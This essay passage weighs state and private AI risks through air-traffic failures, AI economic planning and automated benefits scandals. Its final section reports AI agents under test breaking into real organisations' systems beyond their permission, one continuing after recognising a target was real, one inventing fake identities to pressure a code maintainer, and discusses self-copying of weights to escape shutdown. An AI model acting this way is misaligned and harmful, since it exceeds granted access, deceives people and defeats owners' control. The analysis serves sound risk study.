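Britain's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023 because of one flight plan. The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris, and its route included two points with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and one at Deauville in France. Software at NATS, the company that controls British airspace, searched for DVL to work out where the flight would leave that airspace. It found the American point and calculated an exit point that came before the entry point. The software shut itself down rather than pass on data that might be wrong. The backup then ran the same program on the same plan and shut down too, less than 20 seconds after the main system received the plan.

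Controllers could still see and talk to aircraft, and they had about four hours of stored flight plans. After that, staff would have to enter plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS restricted traffic. Engineers needed five or six hours to restore the system. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, and an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers.

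The United States had its own failure that January. Contractors synchronising a live database with its backup accidentally deleted files from the system that tells pilots about closed runways and other hazards. On the morning of 11 January, the FAA halted domestic departures for about an hour and a half. Airlines delayed roughly 10,000 flights and cancelled more than 1,300.

The next nationwide stop came on 13 November 2026, three days after the FAA announced SMART's expansion. It was the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). The stop lasted about five hours, and CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* traces it to an update of the network that connects the control system. AiSeek's *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights* (2026), a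 news summary, reports that radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres.

The explanations for the ground stop do not mention SMART. The contractor L3Harris blamed incompatible routers and a recent change from copper to fibre, according to News Radio 570 WWNC's *FAA Ground Stop Blamed On Router Incompatibility* (2026). Officials blamed ageing infrastructure, as CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night* reports, but the contractor's account suggests that replacing old equipment contributed to the problem. The FAA then paused router installations nationwide, according to Revell's *FAA pauses router installations nationwide after tech issue caused Friday's ground stop* (2026).

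These cases support premise 3, that state systems reach whole populations, since one bad file or router can delay flights across a whole country. They give little support to the further assumption that a failure will do harm in proportion to that reach, because stopping the traffic kept people safe.

AI could weaken this protection. The British program shut down because it detected that its answer was impossible. A learned model usually produces some answer for any input, so it might have produced a plausible exit point and kept running. That could have spared 700,000 people the disruption or given controllers a false route for an airliner. Designers can add conventional checks that reject impossible answers, but those checks won't catch wrong answers that are possible.

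### When the instruction is wrong

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. While his colleague rested, a controller at the Swiss company Skyguide in Zurich was handling both aircraft and guiding a third toward landing from another workstation. Maintenance work had disabled the conflict alerts on his screen. It had also shut down the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

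The controller noticed the conflict about 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing either crew's TCAS instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

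Each instruction was reasonable on its own. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, or if the cargo jet had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided 17 months earlier after a similar contradiction, but the international rules were still not clear enough about which instruction took priority. After Überlingen, regulators explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

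One automated system, TCAS, issues instructions without a controller, and they take precedence over the controller's when the two conflict. TCAS uses fixed rules and does not learn. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses instructions from a table that engineers computed in advance by optimising over a model of possible encounters. Engineers can test both systems exhaustively by the standards of modern AI, and the systems' jobs are narrow enough for the results to be informative.

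With SMART, by contrast, a bad recommendation could kill someone only if many other things also went wrong. Suppose it underestimates the traffic heading for a sector on a night when few controllers are on duty. Managers who have come to trust it accept the plan, an example of automation bias, and an overloaded controller misses a conflict. The conflict alert and TCAS would also have to fail, or the crews would have to ignore them. Überlingen shows that this many things can go wrong on one night. It also suggests that the risky time is during a partial outage, when some protections are missing but traffic continues.

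### The size of the worst case

The deadliest mid-air collision killed 349 people near Delhi in 1996. The two Japan Airlines jets that nearly collided in 2001 carried 677. A worse accident would have to involve several collisions from one flaw, such as a software error shared by many sectors that sent aircraft into each other's paths at once. Ten collisions between airliners carrying 150 people each would kill 3,000. That is a high estimate of the plausible worst case, because the error would have to get past controllers, conflict alerts and TCAS ten times before anyone stopped the traffic.

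About 5,000 aircraft are in American skies at the busiest times, according to the FAA. Many are small, but at an average of 100 people each they would carry 500,000, which is an upper limit on the number of people at risk. No known failure could make them all crash, since an aircraft that loses contact with the ground still has a pilot, fuel, a flight plan and a collision-avoidance system (TCAS). On 11 September 2001, controllers got about 4,500 aircraft onto the ground in a few hours, with little preparation.

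A large nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia could kill more than 30 million people in its first hours. That is about 10,000 times the death toll in the plausible worst case for air traffic control, and 60 times the toll in the impossible case where every aircraft crashes. The four-premise argument presents the two examples as the same sort of danger. An air traffic control failure can cause delays on the scale of a country, but its worst-case death toll is closer to that of a major industrial accident.

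### Whether the state is the problem

In many countries, organizations other than government departments run air traffic control. Canada sold its system in 1996 to Nav Canada, a private non-profit corporation without shareholders. The British government owns 49% of NATS, and those with a stake in the rest include airlines, pension funds, staff and Heathrow's operator. The Swiss state owns almost all of the company Skyguide. Germany had delegated control of the airspace over Überlingen to Skyguide, so the controller was working for a Swiss company while directing aircraft over Germany.

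The failures have occurred regardless of who owned the system. A part-private company ran the British system that failed in August 2023, and a government agency ran the American one that failed in January 2023. In both cases everyone depended on a single service, and the backup did not prevent the failure. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began in the private sector, when a security company's faulty update grounded flights in several countries.

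The technology also combines private and government involvement. Air Space Intelligence, the start-up that built SMART, won the $875 million contract over Palantir and Thales. Its chief executive calls the technology commercially proven, with major airlines among its users. TCAS has more direct authority over aircraft than SMART does. Private manufacturers make it and airlines own the aircraft that carry it, but governments require it and agree on its standards.

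Nav Canada and NATS are private only on paper, as a defender of the argument could point out, because the law gives them their monopolies. But abolishing the monopolies would not remove the hazard. Two companies separately guiding aircraft through the same airspace would recreate the conflicting instructions at Überlingen unless they shared one picture of the traffic and one set of priorities, and then everyone would depend on that shared system. The task itself requires control to be concentrated. This concentration also weakens the market discipline that Bylund and Bate credit to private firms, since an airline that distrusts Nav Canada cannot hire a rival to guide its aircraft into Toronto.

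Public ownership may matter more for oversight. The FAA both runs American air traffic control and regulates its safety, whereas Canada and Britain have regulators separate from their operators. In October 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress wrote to the FAA, asking it to suspend SMART until the agency had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked what standards SMART had to meet in a planned 90-day evaluation before it expanded nationally. The FAA announced the national expansion 50 days after launch, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. The American case therefore gives some support to premise 4, that states lack the checks that keep private failures small. Separating the regulator from the operator would address that weakness without privatizing air traffic control.

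## AI in economic planning and public administration

People notice an air traffic failure within minutes, because aircraft stop moving or come too close together, but a mistake in a production plan or a benefits rule can go on for years. Because the same rule applies to many people, the fault recurs in case after case. Often there is no rival system to expose it. If one supermarket chain orders too little bread, shoppers can see that its competitors still have some, but a national plan has no competitor to compare it with. The officials who see the damage first usually work for the people who ordered the plan, who may punish them for reporting it.

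Economists have argued for a century over whether central planning could work well even if officials were honest, and computers have been part of that argument since the 1960s.

### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist state could not plan production rationally. He granted that planners can rank finished goods, since anyone can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but he thought they could not value the goods used to make other goods. For example, planners might have to choose between using a river to generate electricity and extending a coal mine. Both projects take years and consume many inputs that have other uses, so comparing them requires a common unit of cost. In a market that unit is the money price, which emerges because owners bid against one another.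 If the state owns all the means of production, nobody trades them and they have no prices. Planners might see what a factory produced, but they would rarely know whether another method would have cost less.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, moved the argument from prices to knowledge. He conceded that the problem would be purely one of logic if one mind had all the relevant information, but that information exists only in scattered pieces. A shipper knows about a half-empty steamer, and a manager knows about an idle machine. Such facts change daily, and they are lost in official statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices pass on what matters without anyone having to collect the rest. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing why.

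The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in 1936 that planners could imitate the market. They would start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of any good for which demand exceeded supply, lower it when supply exceeded demand, and repeat until every market cleared. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange argued that even this process was unnecessary. He answered his critics with "so what's the trouble?" and wrote that a computer could solve the supply and demand equations in less than a second, without the booms and slumps of a real market.

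Lange admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that the actual market would have to confirm a computer's forecasts. He also had a good argument against relying on prices alone, which is that today's prices reflect conditions that a large investment will change. For example, demand for television sets appeared only after someone had created a television industry.

But his reply does not address Hayek's complaint that nobody has the functions *D* and *S*, which a computer needs to find the prices at which demand equals supply.

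### What machine learning changes

Solving the equations is no longer the hard part of economic planning. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) uses a standard model of production, *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* is the total output the economy needs, *A* records how much of each product every sector uses up, and *d* is final demand for each product. A computer solved this for 2,600 sectors in 0.0081 seconds.

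In a fuller simulation with 150 sectors, a planner beat two versions of a market in all fifteen simulated economies. Across the ten main ones, the planner's average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of the two markets. Fernández Salguero explains why this is not evidence that planning works. The program gave the planner the matrix *A* and much else that real planners would have to find out, so Hayek's problem hardly arose. It assigned 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, which left 61 sectors without a firm in a typical economy, and no new firm could enter. It also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

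In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a headquarters and several local managers. λ measures how much more an investment is worth when headquarters coordinates everyone's assets, and α is the share of an investment's value that a manager could realise alone. If headquarters cannot obtain the managers' local knowledge, the managers should own the assets, as Hayek's argument implies. If it can, and there are two managers, central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. AI makes more of that knowledge transferable because models can learn from sales records, sensors and transcripts of skilled people at work.

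AI also increases the number of sites that headquarters can handle. With *N* sites, of which headquarters can process *K*, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 sites and α = 0.5, λ has to exceed about 15 if headquarters can process only 10 of the sites, which means coordination would have to make each investment more than about fifteen times as valuable. If headquarters can process all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.5.

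Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples are firms. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples, and Walmart's central managers took over decisions about what each store would stock. These firms bought flour and labour at market prices, and they would have lost money to rivals if the software had been bad. A planner for a whole economy would have neither market prices nor competitors to guide its decisions. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, has "quibbles" with extending this model to command economies, and notes that AI can also move knowledge away from the centre. A restaurant owner could use it to forecast demand as well as a chain does.

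Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that models do badly in rare situations with little data and that local decisions may be better in turbulent times. This is a significant concession, since Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change.

Other economists are divided. In *Artificial intelligence and economic planning*, Gmeiner and Harper (2024) think AI gives good reason to question the traditional case against planning. Davidson agrees that AI can ease the limits on human calculation but denies that it makes central planning viable. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023), Karras Lambert and Tate Fegley argue that neither big data nor AI solves Mises's economic calculation problem. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) relays a similar argument, that the market is "a social learning process". On this view, much of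 the information a planner would need does not exist until people try things and find out what sells.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) puts Mises's argument into formal logic. It treats the general question of whether some allocation in a given economy would achieve a given policy goal as undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it in every case. This matters less in practice than it may seem to, because a planner has only one economy to run and could settle for a decent approximation. The paper also states that it does not rule out an omniscient planner.

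Machine learning has weakened Hayek's argument more than Mises's. Much of what Hayek's shipper knew is now in a database. But a planner's model would learn what things cost from records of people buying and selling, and if the plan replaced that trade, the records would stop. Mises expected something like this. He wrote that planners would get by for a time on what they remembered of the competitive economy, until conditions changed and the old methods no longer fitted. A model trained on pre-plan prices would be in the same position. "Impossible" was still too strong a word, since the Soviet Union wastefully planned most of its production for six decades, and a government could keep markets for some goods, as Lange assumed it would.

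### A plan fed by false reports

Most people in this debate assume that the planner wants to know the truth. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, which moved Chinese peasants into communes and set unrealistic targets for grain and steel. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the real figure was about 200 million. It then took grain from the villages as if the reports were true, and kept exporting it while people starved. Most estimates of the death toll range from about 16.5 million to 45 million, and many historians and demographers put it near 30 million.

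The famine had causes besides false reports. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in 2015 that rural areas on average had kept enough food to prevent a severe famine, and that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. They argue that the state set its demands in advance under one rule for the whole country, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest fell, so people starved in places that usually had a surplus.

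The planners also had a warning in July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, removed Peng from his post and started a campaign against "rightists". Honest reporting became more dangerous, and the worst year of the famine followed.

A model that estimated crops from satellite images could have bypassed the village reports, an advantage over anything China's planners had in 1958, but a model trained on those reports would have learned their inflated numbers. Neither model would have protected Peng Dehuai, who was dismissed as defence minister in 1959 after he criticized the Great Leap Forward.

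James Scott, a political scientist, looked for what such catastrophes have in common. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he names four conditions that together produce the worst disasters of state planning:

- the state has made nature and society *legible*, with registers, maps and standard categories that officials can work with from a distance;
- its leaders hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an overconfident belief that science can redesign society;
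- it is authoritarian, and willing and able to use force to carry out the design;
- civil society is too weak to resist.

An AI planner would most directly increase legibility, because models can read files, images and transactions that no ministry has the staff to examine. It could also add to the overconfidence, since officials may trust a plan more when a very capable system produced it. AI can reduce the number of willing officials that coercion requires, though it does not itself make a state authoritarian. It could strengthen or weaken civil society, for the reasons Andreen gives.

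China in 1958 met all four conditions. A democracy that bought an AI planner would get more legibility and probably more confidence, but it would still have courts and newspapers. It is easier to judge how well these limit harm by looking at automated systems that democracies have already run.

### Three benefit systems

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records and looked for fraud using fixed rules. One rule spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then honestly claimed benefits appeared to have been earning while on benefits. MiDAS sent such people a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and counted a failure to reply against them. The penalty was four times the disputed sum plus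 interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but if the comparison is roughly fair, involving staff cut the error rate by about half. About 40,000 people faced false accusations. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making findings by software alone later that year, nearly two years after it began. Damages took much longer, because the state argued that nobody could sue it for them. It lost that argument in the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022 and agreed to pay $20 million.

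Australia made almost the same mistake on a larger scale. The Robodebt scheme took each person's annual income from the tax office and divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period under review. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would show A$500 in every fortnight, so the system could treat the person as having hidden income while on benefits. The law required officials to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight.

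Officials had previously used averaging in limited circumstances, and they had checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. The automated scheme was sending 20,000 notices a week by late 2016, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Trials had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, and the system could raise a debt against anyone who did not reply.

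The commission's account reads like a catalogue of ways to suppress a warning:

- Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging.
- When newspapers filled with wrong debts in the summer of 2016–17, ministers attacked the critics.
- Officials gave the national ombudsman a misleading explanation, and his report then served as proof that the scheme was sound.
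- Tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual cases, whereupon the department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest.
- A law firm's draft advice in 2018 said the method was not permissible, and nobody acted on it.

Two people's applications to the Federal Court in 2019 forced the government to get advice from its senior lawyer. It stopped relying solely on averaging that November, a little over three years after the full launch. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion in debts. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of people affected at about 450,000 and the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion. Two mothers told the court about sons who had died by suicide after receiving notices.

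The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the only one of the three to involve machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that gave each claim a risk score between 0 and 1. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* reports that even the officials handling the files did not know its criteria. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm, a type that changes how it works as it processes more cases. One input was whether the claimant had Dutch citizenship, and Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that non-citizens received higher scores as a result.

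The authority used the model to choose whom to investigate, but the damage depended on how it then applied the law. Under its reading, parents could lose the whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the childcare bill. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes a mother who was told to repay four years of allowance in 2012, before the scoring began. The model therefore cannot have caused every case, but it concentrated an already brutal policy on poorer and immigrant families.

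A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and a few journalists pursued the matter until a parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020. The government resigned the following month, about eight years after the model came into use. More than 69,000 people applied for redress, according to a government letter in the archive of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). Officials did not finish assessing their applications until the end of 2025, by which time recognised victims had received €40,400 on average. By July 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Finance was answering questions about whether it had paid some people too much, according to its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

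The three cases support premise 3, on the reach of state systems, since one arithmetical rule was enough to put false debts on hundreds of thousands of people. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the two systems that made the most obvious errors used no machine learning. None of the systems acted against its owners' wishes, and the fault in Robodebt lay in what its owners wanted the software to do. The evidence on premise 4, about the checks on states, is mixed. The checks eventually worked, but they took between two and eight years and came from outside the agencies.

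Machine learning could make such errors less common but harder to contest. A good model might have estimated fortnightly earnings much better than simple averaging did. But the result would still have been an estimate when the law required the actual figure, and claimants could no longer have shown what was wrong with it using a pocket calculator.

### What governments delegate now

Denmark uses algorithms to select welfare recipients for fraud checks. One looks for people who have moved abroad without reporting it, and Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90% of the cases it opened were not fraud. Even a fairly accurate model can produce that share of false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recipients are cheating, and a model catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 8% of the honest ones. It will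 flag 792 honest people, so about 90% of its flags will be wrong. The harm depends on whether a flag leads to a polite question or a stopped payment. Amnesty also objects to the use of nationality, and better accuracy would not resolve that objection.

In the United States, companies working for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began in January 2026 to use AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. A clinician must make any decision to refuse treatment, but the companies earn a share of the money they save. In Michigan, a review found that 44% of the unemployment fraud findings it examined that involved staff as well as software were wrong, which is a reason to ask how much time the Medicare clinicians have to review each case.

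AI has worked less well for cutting budgets. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, used a language model to flag Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts for cancellation. ProPublica found that the program gave the model only the opening pages of each contract, and that the model listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. VA staff reviewed the list before cancelling any contracts.

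DOGE introduced a tool meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* describes similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and Congress, and reports that DOGE's automation had produced few successes or savings. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to draft and amend laws, and Albania appointed an AI "minister" for public tenders, though it is unclear from the title who makes the decisions. British officials use software to sort the public's replies to consultations.

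Governments have used AI least in industrial planning. No government is publicly known to let a model set output targets or prices across an economy. The closest system in operation may be SMART, the American air traffic tool, which advises on how to allocate one scarce resource across the country.

Current uses of AI are therefore far from a planned economy, and better models alone would not close the gap. A planner has to decide what the economy should produce, direct inputs to that end and correct mistakes without market prices. Today's systems sort, flag and draft inside economies that still have those prices. Mises wrote that state enterprises in a market economy can work out whether they are wasting money because the private firms around them reveal what things cost. Similarly, an agency that lets a model choose its contractors can still compare the bids. A famine on the Chinese scale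 would need a government that had abolished those comparisons and silenced the people who could report the result, and no present use of AI in civil administration comes close to that. Another Robodebt would need only a bad rule, a database and officials unwilling to hear that the rule is wrong.

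## How far a rogue private AI could extend its access

A benefits agency can reach hundreds of thousands of people because the law gives it that power, while a private AI starts with whatever its owner or customers connect it to. Under Premise 2, this initial access is small and the AI can gain little more. An AI could try to gain more in roughly six ways: breaking into computers, getting money, persuading people, running copies of itself elsewhere, helping someone make a weapon, and deceiving the people or sensors that a government decision relies on. The evidence is best for computer intrusion, because private models did it several times in 2026.

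### Breaking into computers

To break into a computer system, an AI needs an internet connection, skill at finding weaknesses, and enough time before anyone notices. Defenders can stop it by fixing known flaws, limiting what each account can access, keeping important systems on separate networks, and watching for unusual activity.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model on simulated company networks. It concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had initial access, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. The institute said its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones.

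Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's statement on the incident (2026) says the models used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read data. The agents also entered the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal, but Fortune (2026) reports that they did not compromise Modal itself.

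The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. Such tampering could have harmed every company that builds on those files. Hugging Face shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI deactivated the research model that had carried out most of the intrusion.

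OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected:

- At one company, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
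- Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model used to go further into its infrastructure. The public registry's automatic checks removed the software after about an hour.
- A third model entered one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

More cases followed in August. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which a model broke into a real website, with no known effect beyond that site's own data. It also reports that the AI Security Institute had found 19 cases of agents going beyond the systems they had permission to attack. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and harmed no one, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. The institute contained the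 activity within about an hour of noticing it. In these 19 cases, a government body was operating privately built models.

Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. In October, India's computer emergency response team said that agents under test had accessed confidential data at Indian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026). In December, the search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials. Related attacks yielded such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

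Nobody gave the models access to any of these organisations, so premise 2 is wrong about ordinary company computers. But the July and August incidents do not refute the strong form of the argument, because the harm was small and contained.

The models' aims may have limited the damage more than the defences did. OpenAI describes its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Deleting a database or selling what it found would not help a model get the answer to a test. These incidents are therefore good evidence of how much access the models could get, but not of how much harm they could have done with it.

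### Getting money

Money would let an AI rent computers and pay people. It could earn or steal the money, but it would need somewhere to keep it. Banks and payment companies check their customers' identities, and an AI has no identity documents of its own. To open an account, it would need a stolen identity or a human partner. Otherwise, it could use cryptocurrency.

One of the Anthropic incidents included a small test of this barrier. The model needed an email address to register an account, and the email provider required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that didn't require one and continued, so the financial checks worked but did not stop the attack.

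There is little evidence on how well AI models can earn money, and it dates quickly. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and the model lost money, partly by selling goods below cost. Newer models are much better at paid work such as programming, so a model with a human partner to hold the bank account could probably earn a modest income now.

Theft can bring in far more money. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers were people with state backing and an established money-laundering network. An AI would need a similar network to spend such a sum, because investigators can trace stolen cryptocurrency and exchanges can freeze it.

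### Persuading and hiring people

An AI can extend its physical reach by recruiting people to do things such as sign a lease, install a server or carry a parcel. To recruit someone, it needs a way to make contact, a convincing story and perhaps something to offer. A suspicious colleague or a rule that two people must approve important actions may stop the attempt.

Models have become very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

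A year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. The new study does not quite refute this prediction. They had already objected to tests that measure persuasion by donations, because people often give to charity willingly. An employee who lets a stranger into a control room, by contrast, risks losing a job or going to prison.

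A rogue AI could pay people to help it extend its access, so it might not have to persuade anyone to act against their own interest. It could also approach a very large number of people. If one person in 10,000 agreed to help, 100,000 messages would produce about ten helpers. But the other 99,990 or so recipients would refuse, and some of them would report the attempt, so mass recruitment is hard to keep secret.

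An agent has already tried to manipulate someone to get into a system. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, quotes the AI Security Institute's account of its most serious case. The agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Although nobody had told it to deceive people, it invented several online identities and used them to press the person in charge of the project to approve the code.

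### Running copies elsewhere

If an AI runs only on its owner's computers, the owner can switch it off. To avoid this, the AI would have to copy its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, to machines that someone else controls. The weights of a leading model are very large files that companies guard. Running them takes expensive specialised chips that most home computers lack. Companies that rent out these chips check their customers and watch for unpaid bills.

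RepliBench, a set of tests that the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, broke self-replication into small tasks. The best models at the time could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Today's models are much more capable, so the results probably understate what they could do.

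None of the three models in Anthropic's incidents copied itself to an outside system. In the Hugging Face case, the agents worked through many short-lived computing environments and moved their control system from one public service to another. This looks more like self-copying, but the environments and control system were the agents' tools. OpenAI still ran the models themselves and could turn them off.

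This limit does not apply to a model that anyone can download, because no single owner can switch off every copy. For now, such models are less capable than the leading private ones.

### Helping someone make a weapon

An AI that helps a person make a weapon needs little access of its own, because the person supplies the labor, the laboratory and the materials. It does need someone who intends to make the weapon and has enough skill to follow its advice. The model's safeguards may block the request, suppliers may refuse an order, the police may notice, or the work may fail.

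The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists the possible spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks that more capable AI makes worse. Bengio argues that the few people who would like to kill on a huge scale usually lack the ability, but widely available AI could provide it. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes enormous capital and expertise to build, and destroys one city or region.

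Experiments on whether AI helps people acquire biological weapons have had mixed results. In a small trial that Anthropic published in May 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Carrying out such a plan also takes laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

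The laboratory trial suggests that practical skill was the main obstacle for novices in 2025, but the models it used are now more than a year old. A trained biologist with bad intentions would already have that skill and might gain more from good advice than a novice would.

### Deceiving the people behind a government decision

A private AI could also do harm by tricking a government into acting. It would need to get a false message, recording or instrument reading to someone who acts for the government, and that person would have to believe it without checking. Checking a second source would expose the deception, as it exposed the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

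In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to at least three foreign ministers. An American official called the attempt unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. A person was behind it, but an AI could send such messages itself. Faked recordings have also become more convincing since then.

This route makes premises 2 and 3 harder to separate. If a private AI could cause a government system to fail, the worst case for that system would also be a worst case for private AI. The government would share the responsibility, since the deception could do so much damage only because a state had built a system that was so dangerous when deceived.

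### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography defends against several of these routes. It lets a bank check that a payment order is genuine, a computer check that an update came from its maker, and an official check who sent a message. An AI that found a way to break a widely used method might use it to steal money, enter computers and impersonate officials, because a very large number of systems would become vulnerable at once.

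By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause, but said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

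In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that discoveries should be disclosed carefully but the research should not be slowed, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories or one country. This risk of spread is a reason to fix the weaknesses quickly, but replacing a cryptographic method means updating every device that uses it, which can take years.

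The findings show that private research can turn up knowledge that could matter far beyond the company that holds it, but they don't show that a rogue AI could use the weaknesses. The public does not know which methods the weaknesses affect. People inside the two companies decided what to do with that knowledge, whereas a model that found a similar weakness while nobody was reading its output might not report it. The government now also has knowledge that a state-run agent could use.

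### RAND's study of extinction

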